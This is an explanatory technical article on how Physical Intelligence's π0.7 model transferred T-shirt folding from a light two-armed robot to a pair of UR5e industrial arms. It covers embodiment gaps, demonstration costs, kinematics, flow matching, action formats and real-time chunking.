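# π0.7 folding laundry on UR5e arms: how a skill moved from one robot body to another

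## What Physical Intelligence showed in April 2026

π0.7 is an AI model that controls robots. The company Physical Intelligence published it on 16 April 2026, together with a long series of experiments in which robots made espresso, built cardboard boxes, peeled vegetables and tidied kitchens. In one experiment a pair of UR5e arms, which are heavy industrial arms, folded T-shirts and towels. Physical Intelligence had recorded no laundry folding on those arms. Its folding examples came mostly from a smaller and lighter two-armed robot. Even so, the UR5e pair folded a T-shirt successfully in 80% of its attempts, close to the rate of experienced human operators who steered the same arms through the task for the first time.

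Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), says of the UR5e pair folding laundry that "to our surprise it could do this consistently". "Consistently" here means about four shirts in five. The company's robots had folded laundry since 2024, so the surprise was that the skill worked on different arms.

### One arm or two, and how new?

The robot that folded the shirts had two UR5e arms, each with a two-finger gripper, and one model controlled both. Short accounts of the experiment can suggest a single arm, because UR5e is the name of one arm and, in its own post on X that day, the company called it "a new robot (UR5e)". A single UR5e does appear in the technical paper, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), but in a different test, where it put shirts into a grocery bag.

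π0.7's training data included tasks done on the UR5e pair, but no folding. Ai and colleagues describe two jobs for which all the data came from this pair: putting a pouch into a backpack, and nesting plastic food containers and stacking their lids. The company's announcement lists the pair among the "most underrepresented" robots in the training set, which means that there was little data from it. It is therefore also a mistake to think that π0.7 had never controlled these arms before. ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills* says that the model folded T-shirts "despite the absence of training data for this specific platform", and the words "a new robot" in the announcement could give the same impression. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* correctly says that the company lacked folding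 data for this robot.

π0.7 had trained on laundry folding and on moving these two arms, but not on these two arms folding laundry. The April experiment is therefore not evidence that the model could fold shirts with a robot entirely absent from its training, which would be considerably more remarkable.

### The company and its earlier models

Physical Intelligence was founded in 2024 by people from Google DeepMind, Stanford and Berkeley. Its aim, according to its home page, is a model that "will control any robot to do any task". Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, relays a Bloomberg report from late October that the company had raised money at a valuation of $11.5 billion earlier in the year, was in talks to raise at least $1 billion more at about $20 billion, and had no revenue. The company offers its models for use on other makers' robots, so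 it has an obvious interest in skills that carry over from one robot to another.

π0.7 is the latest in a line of general-purpose models. The first, π0, came out on 31 October 2024, and Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) presents it as a prototype: the company trained it on data from eight of its own robot set-ups, the UR5e pair among them, as well as on public datasets. To get π0 to take clothes from a dryer and fold them into a stack, the researchers still had to fine-tune it, which means training it further on data for that one job. With π0.5, in April 2025, they turned to unfamiliar places. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), robots clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, although new skills and great dexterity were explicitly not the goal. π0.6 followed in November 2025 as a refinement on a slightly larger base. Alongside it, Physical Intelligence's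 *π∗0.6* (2025) introduced a variant that also practised its tasks, with people correcting its mistakes and with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the results of the robot's own attempts determine which behaviour to strengthen. That variant made espresso from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night, but the company tuned it separately for espresso, for boxes and for laundry. π0.7 does all three at about the same level as a single model, without any such tuning. The UR5e experiment then asked for something that none of the tuning had covered, a familiar task on arms that had never done it.

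### Where a robot's skills come from

To fold laundry, a robot needs a policy, a program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. A fixed script is enough for a factory arm that welds the same spot all day, but it is of little use for laundry, which can crumple in so many ways. The policy takes in camera images and the current angles of the robot's joints, outputs a short sequence of movements, and then repeats the process with new images and angles.

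Developers train a shirt-folding policy on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the task, rather than coding it by hand. Each demonstration pairs what the cameras showed at each moment with the movement that followed. A person usually makes one by steering the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. Training adjusts the policy until it produces movements like the operator's in situations like the recorded ones.

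π0.7 and its predecessors are policies of a particular type, the vision-language-action model or VLA. Developers start from a vision-language model, which has already trained on enormous numbers of images and texts from the web and can, for instance, answer questions about a photograph. They then train it on robot data until it can output movements as well as words. The web material helps with matters such as what a hamper looks like and what belongs in it. It contains no motor commands, though, so a VLA still depends on robot recordings for the movements themselves.

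Those recordings tie a skill to a machine. Language models could draw on the web, as Physical Intelligence pointed out when it released π0, but no comparable store of robot data exists. Teaching a robot a new skill therefore took large amounts of data "with that particular robot and for that particular application". Data from another robot is a poor substitute because a demonstration records the movements of one body. The same joint angles that bring a short arm's gripper to the hem of a shirt will take a longer arm's gripper somewhere else. The movements also need to be precise. Physical Intelligence explained in 2025 that a small error puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, which makes a larger error more likely, and the errors compound until the attempt fails. For example, a gripper that closes slightly off the hem leaves the cloth in a position that no operator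 had to deal with.

Researchers use the word embodiment for a particular robot body, including its arms, grippers, cameras, mounting and command rate. Cross-embodiment transfer means performing a task on one robot (the target) when the training data for that task came from another (the source). In the folding experiment, the source was mostly the light two-armed robot and the target was the UR5e pair. An attempt is zero-shot if the training data held no example of that task on that robot. The data may still include the same task on other robots or other tasks on the same robot, and for the UR5e pair it included some of both.

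Mixing data from several robots was already normal practice before π0.7, and it helped. Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 that each lacked one kind of data, then tested them by having a mobile robot put unfamiliar kinds of objects into a drawer. It reported that the full model succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 74% without the web data and 49% without the data from other types of robot that it had assembled for π0. But those other robots' data supplemented about 400 hours of data from the mobile robot itself, whereas π0.7 had no data of the UR5e pair folding laundry.

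### What a fresh set of demonstrations costs

If a skill does not transfer, somebody has to record it again on the new robot. Most of the expense is people's time. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) estimates that labour for teleoperated data in North America costs about $290 per usable hour, or $190 to $520 depending on the assumptions, excluding the robot, the room and setup. It also cites a quote from China of about $117 an hour for custom data, with all costs included. To fine-tune π0, Physical Intelligence used about 5 hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the most complex. At the North American rate, that is roughly $1,450 to $29,000 or more in labour for one task on one robot.

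An hour of robot data costs much more than an hour of somebody's wages because someone has to put everything back after each attempt. In *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026), one person steered the robot while another reset the robot and the scene. Each demonstration of closing a laptop or pulling a curtain took about 141 seconds of human time on average, counting both people. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) also counts two people per robot and gives a figure of about 14 minutes of demonstration for each hour that a person works, so an hour of recordings takes more than four hours of labour. A person who films the task done by hand gets about 45 minutes of footage in an hour.

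Simple tasks take less time to demonstrate. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), operators needed about 48 seconds, including resets, to record each demonstration of an arm placing objects, so they recorded 150 in two hours. The time per demonstration didn't fall as they recorded more. Laundry is one of the slower tasks. In *RoboPaint* (2026), trained operators recorded the same tasks both by teleoperation and with their own hands. Teleoperation took about two and a half times as long for picking up and placing an object, but about five times as long for folding clothes, where two grippers have to work together and handle the fabric gently.

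All five of these works propose a cheaper replacement for teleoperation, so emphasizing how slow it is helps their case. The price per hour is also an estimate based on assumptions about wages and working speed. The timings are harder to dispute because they come from different robots and tasks, and in each case the human hours grow in step with the data.

Demonstrations are probably harder to collect on the UR5e pair than on the average robot. Its arms are heavy and have high inertia, and its grippers are relatively imprecise, so operators find it hard to steer. Ai and colleagues say collecting demonstrations on industrial arms of this kind is "substantially more expensive and difficult" than on light, low-cost robots, though they don't give a figure for the difference. If a heavy robot can run a skill recorded on a light one, much of that expense can be avoided.

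Most users still have to record training data on their own robots. On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how partners had been getting results with them: "collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot", then use the failures to choose what to record next. The company promises that its newest model needs less data for this than earlier ones did.

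## The two robots and why copying the movements fails

Playing the light robot's laundry demonstrations back on the UR5e pair would not fold a shirt, because the two robots differ in size, weight, placement and grippers. Researchers call such differences between source and target robots the embodiment gap. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly, for whatever still separates a shared model or dataset from working movements on a particular robot.

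A policy that had learned only which joint angles go with which view of a shirt would go wrong on the new arms in much the same way as a played-back recording, even though it reacts to its camera images.

### Two light arms and two heavy ones

The source robot is stationary and has two lightweight arms at the same edge of a table, with six joints each. The UR5e arms also have six joints each, and both robots have a gripper with two parallel fingers on each arm, a camera facing the work, and another camera on each wrist. Physical Intelligence still calls the transfer a significant challenge because the UR5e arms are much longer and heavier than the arms used to collect most of its data, have a different shape, and stand at the sides of the table.

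Universal Robots' *UR5e Technical specification* lists a weight of 20.7 kg per arm, including the cable. Physical Intelligence does not give dimensions for its light arms, but broadly similar commercial arms, such as those described in AgileX's *PiPER 6-DoF* and Trossen Robotics' *ViperX-300 6DOF*, give an idea of the scale. The PiPER weighs 4.2 kg, about a fifth as much as a UR5e.

| Arm | Reach | Payload | Repeatability |
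|---|---|---|---|
| UR5e | 850 mm | 5 kg | ±0.03 mm |
| PiPER | 626 mm | 1.5 kg | ±0.1 mm |
| ViperX-300 | 750 mm | 0.75 kg | 1 mm |

The ViperX-300 is lighter than the UR5e and reaches almost as far, but it can carry much less.

The last column gives repeatability, which is how closely an arm returns to a point it has visited before. The UR5e is far better on this measure, and Trossen Robotics also lists an accuracy of only 5 to 8 mm for the ViperX-300. Yet Physical Intelligence describes the UR5e pair as less suitable for very precise grasps. In folding, the fingers have to close on a thin layer of fabric while the arm is moving and its commands keep changing. An arm that stops within a fraction of a millimetre of the right place can still fumble the hem if its fingers are the wrong shape or it responds slowly. The UR5e pair has Robotiq grippers, and Physical Intelligence names the shape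 of the gripper and fingers as one reason these arms have to handle cloth differently.

### The same joint angles on a longer arm

To see what length alone does, imagine a flat arm with two links, like an upper arm and a forearm lying on a table. The shoulder turns the upper arm 30° away from a reference line. The elbow then bends the forearm a further 60°, measured from the direction of the upper arm, so the forearm points 90° away from the line. If the links have lengths L₁ and L₂, the hand is at

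x = L₁ cos 30° + L₂ cos 90°

y = L₁ sin 30° + L₂ sin 90°

With two links of 0.30 m, those two angles put the hand at (0.26, 0.45) m. The corresponding links of the UR5e measure 0.425 m and 0.392 m, according to Universal Robots' *DH Parameters for calculations of kinematics and dynamics*. With those lengths, the same angles put the hand at about (0.37, 0.60) m, about 19 cm away. That is more than the 5 inches (12.7 cm) of error allowed in scoring the folding trials, and picking up a hem requires far more accuracy than the scoring does.

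Some light arms have links shorter than 0.30 m. The Lite 6, another small six-joint arm, has a 200 mm upper arm and a forearm of about 244 mm, based on dimensions in a UFACTORY data sheet (2023). In the same simplified drawing, its hand would be about 33 cm from the UR5e's.

Moving the shirt by 19 cm would correct the error for only one posture, because the size and direction of the error depend on how far the elbow bends. For the 0.30 m arm and the UR5e, the error is about 22 cm with the elbow straight, 16 cm at a right angle and 6 cm with the elbow bent by 150°. The path also changes shape, because the UR5e's upper arm is 1.42 times as long as the example arm's, while its forearm is only 1.31 times as long. If the UR5e were an exact enlargement of the smaller arm, the copied angles would trace the right path at a larger scale, and the robot could fold a proportionally larger shirt.

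The placement of the arms adds a second error. Both arms of the light robot reach out over the table from the same edge. If the UR5e arms face each other from opposite sides, a fold that moves the light robot's grippers forward side by side would move the UR5e grippers towards each other. Even if the arms had identical links, a 10 cm movement in a direction 90° off would end about 14 cm from where it should.

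### Copying the gripper's path instead

An obvious remedy is to copy the path of the gripper instead of the joint angles and have each robot calculate its own angles, which is called inverse kinematics. This is easy for the flat arm. The longer arm can put its hand at (0.26, 0.45) m with a shoulder angle of about 12° and an elbow angle of about 101°, which eliminates the 19 cm error.

*DEX-PHD* (2026) presents a handheld device for recording demonstrations and software for replaying one gripper path on several robots. The software solves the inverse kinematics separately for each robot and keeps every joint within its limits of angle, speed and acceleration. It also shifts the starting pose for each robot so that the whole path stays within reach. That last step is awkward with laundry, because shifting the path means moving the shirt too, and two arms on opposite sides of a table have to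 reach the same shirt.

The remedy often works between similar arms. In *FeasibleCap* (2026), recordings fitted to a Franka arm succeeded in 7 of 10 replays on a different arm, the RM75, compared with 8 of 10 for recordings fitted to the RM75 itself. Ten replays are too few to distinguish the two rates. Both arms have seven joints, one more than they need to position and orient the gripper, so they can move the elbow while the gripper stays still, which neither robot in the folding experiment can do.

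A new arm's brand and size matter less than how much of the path it can reach. In *RichMap*, Lu, Ma and Pan (2026) trained policies to push blocks into target squares with an xArm6 arm, then ran them unchanged on three arms from Universal Robots. The success rate was 95.4% on the xArm6 and 95.2% on the medium-sized UR5, but 76.0% on the larger UR10 and 64.6% on the smaller UR3. Lu and colleagues traced the losses to an area close to the base, where the UR3 and UR10 can reach different poses from the xArm6 and tended to get tangled. When they steered the policies away from that area, the UR3's success rate rose to about 91%, largely because it pushed blocks to the farther square instead.

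That is fairly encouraging for the UR5e, because its main links match the UR5's in length to within a tenth of a millimetre. But pushing a block takes one arm and no grip, while folding a shirt requires the robot to grip the two sleeves and the hem wherever they are.

The arm also has to copy the gripper's orientation. Trossen Robotics explains that a gripper's pose takes six numbers to describe, three for position and three for orientation, and that a six-joint arm can control all six independently. It has no spare joint, though, so only a handful of arm postures will produce any given pose. The UR5e's wrist can probably turn far enough, since every joint of the arm turns up to 360° either way, whereas the last three joints of the PiPER turn only about 106°, 75° and 100°, according to InDro Robotics' *Technical Specifications*. The difficulty is finding room for the rest of the arm. Suppose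 the fingertips are 25 cm beyond the joint that tilts the gripper. When the gripper points straight down at a hem, that joint is 25 cm above the table. If the gripper tilts 60° from vertical with the fingertips still on the hem, the joint drops to 12.5 cm above the table and moves about 22 cm sideways. A slim forearm may fit into that space where a thick one would hit the table. A grasp angle that suits the light robot can therefore be a poor choice for a UR5e, and π0.7 did grip the cloth at a different angle.

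Collisions are a problem even with the gripper upright. In the flat example, the longer arm put its hand in the right place, but its elbow ended up about 17 cm from where the shorter arm's elbow had been. The person who recorded the demonstration steered around obstacles near the shorter arm's elbow and had no reason to consider where the longer arm's elbow would go. Thicker arms are also more likely to hit things. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) compares two arms doing the same tasks and attributes the worse results of one mainly to its larger, rounder links, which are more likely to bump into their surroundings. When two arms work over one shirt, they can also hit each other.

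*Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body* (Kallakuri, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. Kallakuri took 42 phone recordings of people moving objects and calculated how eight simulated robots could move the same objects along the same paths, with each robot choosing its own grasp. A robot passed if it kept the object within 5 cm and 15° of its recorded path for at least 85% of the time. Only 31.2% of the 157 combinations of robot and recording passed, and collisions accounted for 52.4% of the failures. The pass rate might well be higher for the folding robots, because two robot grippers differ less from each other than a human hand differs from a gripper. Kallakuri founded the company that is developing the method, and so had little reason to understate the pass rate.

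Even a reachable path without collisions leaves the weight of the arm to deal with. A mass is harder to start and stop turning the farther it is from the joint, and the effect grows with the square of the distance. The upper arm of a UR5e alone weighs 8.06 kg, nearly twice as much as a whole PiPER. A rough calculation from the masses that Universal Robots publishes, with each link as a single point, suggests that turning a fully stretched UR5e at the shoulder is like swinging a 3.7 kg weight on a one-metre pole, before anyone attaches a gripper. (The same document sets the inertia of most UR5e links to zero as negligible. That refers to each link turning about its own centre, a small part of the total.)

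On both robots, a simple controller pushes each joint towards its commanded angle, harder the farther away it is, and damps the motion to limit overshoot. The heavier UR5e arms need more force to follow the same commands, and they receive commands 20 times a second instead of 50. Even if the commanded path is perfect, the fold can come out crooked because one gripper lags behind the other. If this happens while the two are carrying a shirt, the fabric between them either pulls tight and may slip out of the fingers, or sags and lands in a heap.

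Writing about control in general, Domae and colleagues similarly point out that two robots can move their grippers through the same displacement with different physical results, because different grippers touch the object differently. This may help explain why Physical Intelligence saw no clear benefit when its earlier models commanded gripper positions instead of joint angles.

### Why cloth is difficult

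These errors would matter less if the object were a mug. A mug keeps its shape, so six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a gripper that arrives a centimetre off centre will usually still pick it up. Kallakuri's method needs that kind of description because it uses the object's path as the standard for every robot. It rejects cloth before any robot moves, because cloth has no single position and orientation to follow.

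A shirt can lie in a practically unlimited number of ways. *Right-Side-Out* (2025), a paper about robots turning garments the right way out, notes that garments also hide much of their own surface and move in complicated ways when pulled. According to the paper, a second arm lets a robot do more with a garment, but it makes planning harder and the arms may collide. The shirts in the UR5e trials started flat on the table, so the robot didn't have to find a sleeve in a crumpled pile, but it still had to deal with whatever shape the shirt took after each movement.

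A flat shirt is also hard to grip. Its hem is a few millimetres thick at most and lies directly on the table. The fingers catch nothing or only the upper layer if they close slightly too high, and they press into the table if they come down too low. A thick fingertip can also push the edge away before it gets underneath. The right height and angle depend on the shape of the fingers, so a grasp that the operators perfected with one gripper may not work with another.

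Folding then requires many such grasps in sequence. *PVI* (2026), which proposes a way to give robot policies extra visual information, demonstrates two arms folding a garment in eight stages. The arms pinch a sleeve, drag the garment into shape without wrinkling it, fold both sleeves at once and fold the body in half edge to edge. Next they slide the cloth while controlling its tension, and one arm holds the garment down while the other lifts the collar. They then make a final fold and carefully lift the garment onto the stack. Several stages need both grippers to move in time with each other, and every stage starts from the cloth as the previous one left it.

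A small early error can grow as the robot continues. Suppose it folds a shirt in half and lays the upper edge 4 cm short of the lower one. The fold may look acceptable, but for the next fold the gripper has to grasp both layers at once. If it pinches only the part of the lower layer that sticks out, it lifts that layer and leaves the upper one behind or drags it out of place. A person would notice the gap and straighten the shirt first, but a robot playing back a recording would carry on with the next movement.

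## How one network controls different arms

π0.7 does not replay a recording. On the UR5e pair it computes a new run of movements about once a second from fresh camera images, so it can respond to an edge that has landed in the wrong place. It does this on every robot with the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

### From camera image to motor

After the UR5e pair folds in one sleeve, π0.7 computes the next movement from images, joint readings and a prompt. It accepts up to four camera views, and the UR5e pair supplies three. Each view can include up to six past frames, taken one second apart. The joint readings cover the present and the same past moments. The prompt is mostly text that names the task and the current step, but it may also include predicted images of the scene a few seconds ahead.

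The larger part of the network is the backbone, a vision-language model with 4 billion weights that Physical Intelligence took from Google's Gemma 3. Its vision encoder, which makes up about a tenth of the backbone, converts each view into tokens, lists of numbers that the backbone can process alongside the tokens for words. The encoder compresses each view into the same number of tokens as a single frame, however many past frames the view includes. One matrix multiplication converts the joint readings, a short list of angles, into a token as long as the others.

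A smaller network, the action expert, has 860 million weights and uses the backbone's internal results. It outputs an action chunk, a sequence of 50 commands, each with a target for every joint and gripper. Splitting the network saves time because the backbone processes the images only once per chunk, while the expert makes several passes over the commands. π0 had the same two-part design. On a consumer graphics card, Physical Intelligence measured 32 ms for one pass through π0's backbone and a total of 27 ms for ten passes through its expert.

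Software then sends the commands to the robot one at a time. On each joint, the controller that turns these targets into force is a PD controller (short for proportional-derivative), in its simplest form:

force = K_p × (target angle − actual angle) − K_d × speed

K_p and K_d are fixed settings for stiffness and damping, so the network doesn't have to calculate how hard a 20 kg arm must push. However, its targets must still work when the arm lags behind them.

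### The training objective

Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. Physical Intelligence writes the objective as

max_θ E_D [ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t) ]

with these symbols:

- θ is the full set of weights.
- D is the training data, and E_D is the average over examples from it.
- a_{t:t+H} is the action chunk in the recording from time step t onwards. H is its length, 50 steps.
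- o_{t−T:t} is the recent observations, meaning the images and joint readings from T steps earlier up to now.
- C_t is the context, another word for the prompt.
- π_θ(a | o, C) is the probability that the policy assigns to chunk a, given those observations and that context. (Angles vary continuously, so strictly it is a probability density.)

The logarithm gives equal proportional changes equal weight. Raising the probability of a recorded chunk from 1% to 2% improves the objective as much as raising another from 40% to 80%, so the objective heavily penalizes the policy for assigning a near-zero probability to something an operator did.

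The formula averages over examples from both the light arms and the UR5e pair, and all of them adjust the same weights. Whatever the network learns about hems from one robot is therefore at least available when it controls the other, although no term in the formula refers to a folded shirt or to transfer between robots. The robot with the most data also has the most influence on the average. For π0, Physical Intelligence reduced this imbalance by weighting each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is its number of samples. A combination with 100 times as much data as another then counts about 7 times as much. This weighting cannot help when n is zero, as it was for laundry on the UR5e pair.

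### Flow matching: from random numbers to a movement

If the network were trained to output one best chunk by minimising squared error, which would be simpler, it would average the good answers when the data contained two. If half the operators started with the left sleeve and half with the right, it would send the gripper to the middle of the shirt.

π0.7's action expert avoids this with flow matching, a method also common in image generation. During training, software takes a recorded chunk A, draws random noise ε of the same size and blends the two:

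x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The blend x is pure noise at τ = 0 and the recorded chunk at τ = 1. The expert receives x, τ and the backbone's results, and learns to output v = A − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the recorded chunk A.

For two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, a chunk contains 50 × 14 = 700 numbers, but one is enough to show the procedure. Suppose its recorded value is 0.8 (where 1 is a typical movement), the noise is −1.2 and τ is 0.3. The blend is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (−1.2) = −0.6, and the correct output is 0.8 − (−1.2) = 2.0.

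When the robot is working, the expert has no recorded action to use as a target. It starts from noise and takes five steps, each time adding 0.2 × v to the current value. If v is right at every step, the value goes from −1.2 through −0.8, −0.4, 0 and 0.4 to 0.8.

Now let −1 stand for the left sleeve and +1 for the right, with both equally common in the data. Starting from 0.5, a perfectly trained expert would move the value to 0.40, 0.33, 0.34, 0.60 and finally 1.00. The first step goes towards 0, the average of the two sleeves, because pure noise carries no information about which one to choose. As τ rises, a value of about 0.34 becomes much more likely to belong to a right-sleeve recording than to a left-sleeve one, so the steps turn towards the right. A start at −0.5 leads to the left sleeve in the same way, and only a start at exactly 0 would end in the middle.

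π0 took ten such steps for each chunk, so π0.7 runs its expert half as often. When training π0, Physical Intelligence also chose noisy blends more often than nearly finished ones. The company's reasoning was that camera images narrow down the right movement far more than a caption narrows down a picture, which makes even the average movement hard to predict.

### Keeping the expert's errors out of the backbone

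Training normally corrects every weight that contributed to an error. Working back from the output to the input, it computes a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the correction. In a VLA, the corrections would run from the action expert into the backbone. But the expert starts with random weights, so its early corrections can overwrite some of what the backbone learned from the web.

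Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the damage on π0, their own company's model, in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. When told to put a spoon in a bin, the robot picked up a piece of trash instead. They also tried to protect the backbone by freezing it and training only the new parts, but the resulting policy scored 0%. Web images and text had not prepared the backbone to control a robot, so it had to keep learning.

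The remedy was to block the expert's gradients from reaching the backbone and give the backbone its own training task on the same recordings. A tokenizer named FAST describes each joint's movement over a chunk as a mixture of slow and fast waves, rounds the result and compresses it into a short series of tokens. The backbone learns to predict these one after another, as a language model predicts words. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a recent survey, treats the loss of knowledge and the slower training as general risks of attaching an untrained expert. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), π0.5 learned in two phases, first from tokens and then with the expert attached, whereas π0.6 combined the two while blocking the expert's gradients. π0.7 uses the same method as π0.6.

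Generating FAST tokens would be too slow for controlling the robot. Driess and colleagues report that a version of π0 that used them needed about 750 ms to predict one second of movement, compared with 73 ms for the ordinary π0 on the same type of graphics card. π0.7 therefore uses FAST tokens only in training, where the expert has no access to them and so cannot copy the answer.

In the training data, the UR5e pair does only jobs other than folding laundry. A policy that gave little weight to its instructions might therefore reach for a food container when its cameras show those arms. To fold a shirt, it has to give the prompt more weight than the tasks it learned to associate with the arms.

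### One output format for different robots

This kind of network needs a fixed output size, but robots have different numbers of joints. For π0, Physical Intelligence set the size to 18 numbers, enough for the largest robot in its data, which had two six-joint arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a torso that moves up and down. For smaller robots, it filled the unused places with zeros, which is called zero-padding.

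| Robot in π0's training | Numbers per command |
|---|---|
| One UR5e | 7 |
| One Franka arm | 8 |
| UR5e pair | 14 |
| Light two-armed table-top robots | 14 |
| Two arms on a mobile base | 16 or 17 |

π0.5 continued to use simple linear layers to carry action numbers into and out of the network, and its state included the height of the torso and the speed of the base as well as the joints, as Physical Intelligence describes.

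Padding makes the lists equally long, but the same place can still mean different things on different robots. The Franka arm has seven joints and the UR5e has six. If each robot fills the places in order, the seventh number turns a joint on the Franka but moves the gripper on the UR5e. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) avoids this with 72 places that each have a fixed physical role. An arm without a seventh joint leaves that place empty, and the later numbers stay where they are. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), such fixed roles align robots better than padding does. The survey also describes a third option, which gives each robot its own input and output layers around a shared core.

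*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a model that shares less between robots. Grippers share the same slots, because opening and closing mean much the same on any robot, but arms with different geometry or numbers of joints have separate slots.

The two folding robots' arms have the same number of joints, so the same position in the network's output can stand for the left elbow on both. This largely avoids the problem of mismatched positions, but equal joint angles still put the two robots' grippers in different places. *HiMoE-VLA* (2025) concludes from such differences that joint data from different robots "cannot be directly aligned". This is a good reason not to copy angles from one robot to another, but a network can still learn to output different angles for the same shirt if it can tell the robots apart.

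### What tells the model which arms it has

The example prompt in Physical Intelligence's paper, for peeling vegetables, specifies the task, the current step, the desired speed and quality, and whether to use joint control, but not the robot. Some other models receive a label for the robot or the dataset. *Green-VLA* (2026) adds a description of the robot and its type of control to the prompt, and *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses special tokens that the model learns for each dataset.

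π0.7 has to work out the body from its images and joint readings, and both contain plenty of evidence. The front camera shows heavy arms at the sides of the table or slim ones at the near edge, and the wrist cameras show the fingers. The joint readings help because a gripper in a given place in the image goes with different angles on each robot. Past frames and readings add how far the arm has moved in the last few seconds.

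If the network misidentified the robot, it would also get the size of each movement wrong. To turn a joint by 30° in a second, it has to move the target by 1.5° per command on the UR5e, which takes 20 commands a second, but by only 0.6° on the other robots, which take 50. If it sent the UR5e commands meant for the other robots, the joint would turn at only 12° a second and go to the wrong place.

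The network's inputs don't include the length of the arms. From the UR5e pair's other tasks, such as stacking container lids, the network can learn which angles bring the grippers to which points in the image. From the light robot, it can learn where to take hold of a shirt and what to do next. Folding on the UR5e would then combine the two. This account is plausible, but the folding trials measured how well the shirts turned out, and the network could have achieved the same result in a less orderly way.

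Leaving out the label is useful because a learned token for a robot is meaningless until the model has trained on that robot. Cameras and joint sensors supply information about any body from the start, although the model may not be able to use it well on a completely unfamiliar one.

### Fifty steps at two speeds

Every chunk has 50 steps, but how long each step lasts depends on the robot's command rate. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a newer chunk. Computing a chunk takes from 38 ms for the simplest version of the model to 127 ms when past frames and predicted images are included.

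| | UR5e pair, 20 Hz | Other robots, 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 2.5 s | 1 s |
| 25 steps | 1.25 s | 0.5 s |
| 15 steps | 0.75 s | 0.3 s |
| 127 ms of computing | 2.5 steps | 6.4 steps |

If the arms stopped to wait for each new chunk, they would move jerkily. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) avoids this by computing the new chunk while the robot continues with the old one. In the worst case, the UR5e pair carries out about three more commands before the new chunk is ready, and a light robot carries out about seven.

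Overlapping chunks can contain conflicting commands because each chunk starts from new random noise. The old chunk might move the arm toward the left sleeve and the new one toward the right. Averaging the commands doesn't solve this, because the average of two good movements may be a bad one. Physical Intelligence tried averaging with π0, found that it made the policy worse, and went back to carrying out part of each chunk unchanged.

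π0.7 uses the method from *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025). The commands that the robot will carry out during the computation form a fixed beginning, and the expert fills in the rest. If three steps will pass, the expert receives those three and generates the other 47 to follow on from them. An arm already moving towards the left sleeve is then likely to continue there. In training, π0.7 practised with delays of 0 to 12 steps, which is up to 240 ms at 50 Hz and 600 ms at 20 Hz, so the 127 ms worst case is comfortably within range for both.

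The method makes the motion smooth, but the robot still reacts late to surprises. Suppose the cloth slips out of the fingers just after the cameras take an image. With 25 steps per chunk, the next computation starts 25 steps later, and on the UR5e pair its result arrives up to three steps after that. The arms could move for 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds, as if they still held the cloth. A light robot could take up to 32 steps to react, but at its faster rate that is only 0.64 seconds. With 15 steps per chunk, the delays fall to 0.9 and 0.44 seconds. π0 already ran fewer steps between computations on slower robots, 16 at 20 Hz and 25 at 50 Hz, which reduced the difference in delay but didn't remove it.

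### Joint angles or gripper positions

π0.7 trained on two command formats: joint angles and end-effector commands, which specify the gripper's position and orientation. A word in the prompt selects the format, and separate software converts end-effector commands into joint angles, a step called inverse kinematics. In the folding trials, π0.7 commanded joint angles directly.

Physical Intelligence found no substantial difference between joint commands and end-effector commands on tasks that required transfer between robots, although end-effector commands look more portable. *JoyAI-RA 0.1* (2026) points out that, in its own version, the same numbers can represent the same displacement and rotation whatever the shape of the arm. Physical Intelligence made its comparison with earlier models and then used joint control for the main transfer experiments. The result gives no reason to prefer end-effector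 commands, but it does not establish how π0.7 would have folded shirts with them.

The largest independent comparison had more mixed results. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained more than 500 policies and ran over 13,000 trials on real robots for *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*. Joint commands did better overall, especially with flow matching, where the best joint version averaged 88.0 points and the best end-effector version averaged 82.9. With simpler regression policies, the gap was only 1.3 points. When they trained on two kinds of arm together, or adapted π0 to a new set of tasks, the end-effector format did relatively better and sometimes beat joint commands.

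They attribute the pattern to what each format requires the network to learn. With joint commands, the network has to learn the geometry of the arm, which takes data and a capable model. End-effector commands leave the geometry to inverse kinematics, which works poorly near certain postures, where a tiny movement of the gripper requires a very large movement of the joints. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) describes much the same trade-off, with better generalisation from end-effector commands and more dependable execution from joint commands. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also found that joint commands worked better on a real Franka arm, but it used only that type of robot, so its results don't show which format transfers better.

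Scale may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues gave most of their policies 250 demonstrations per task and found that joint commands benefited more as data and training increased. Physical Intelligence had trained even π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. A model with that much experience may have learned each arm's geometry well enough that inverse kinematics adds little.

Gripper commands also don't fully carry over between these two robots. The arms stand in different places around the table, so the same numbers, measured from each arm's base, describe different directions on the two robots. *JoyAI-RA 0.1* deals with this by measuring movements relative to the camera. Even then, copying the operators' gripper path would have kept the tilted grasp they often used to press the fabric against the table, whereas π0.7 brought the UR5e's gripper straight down.

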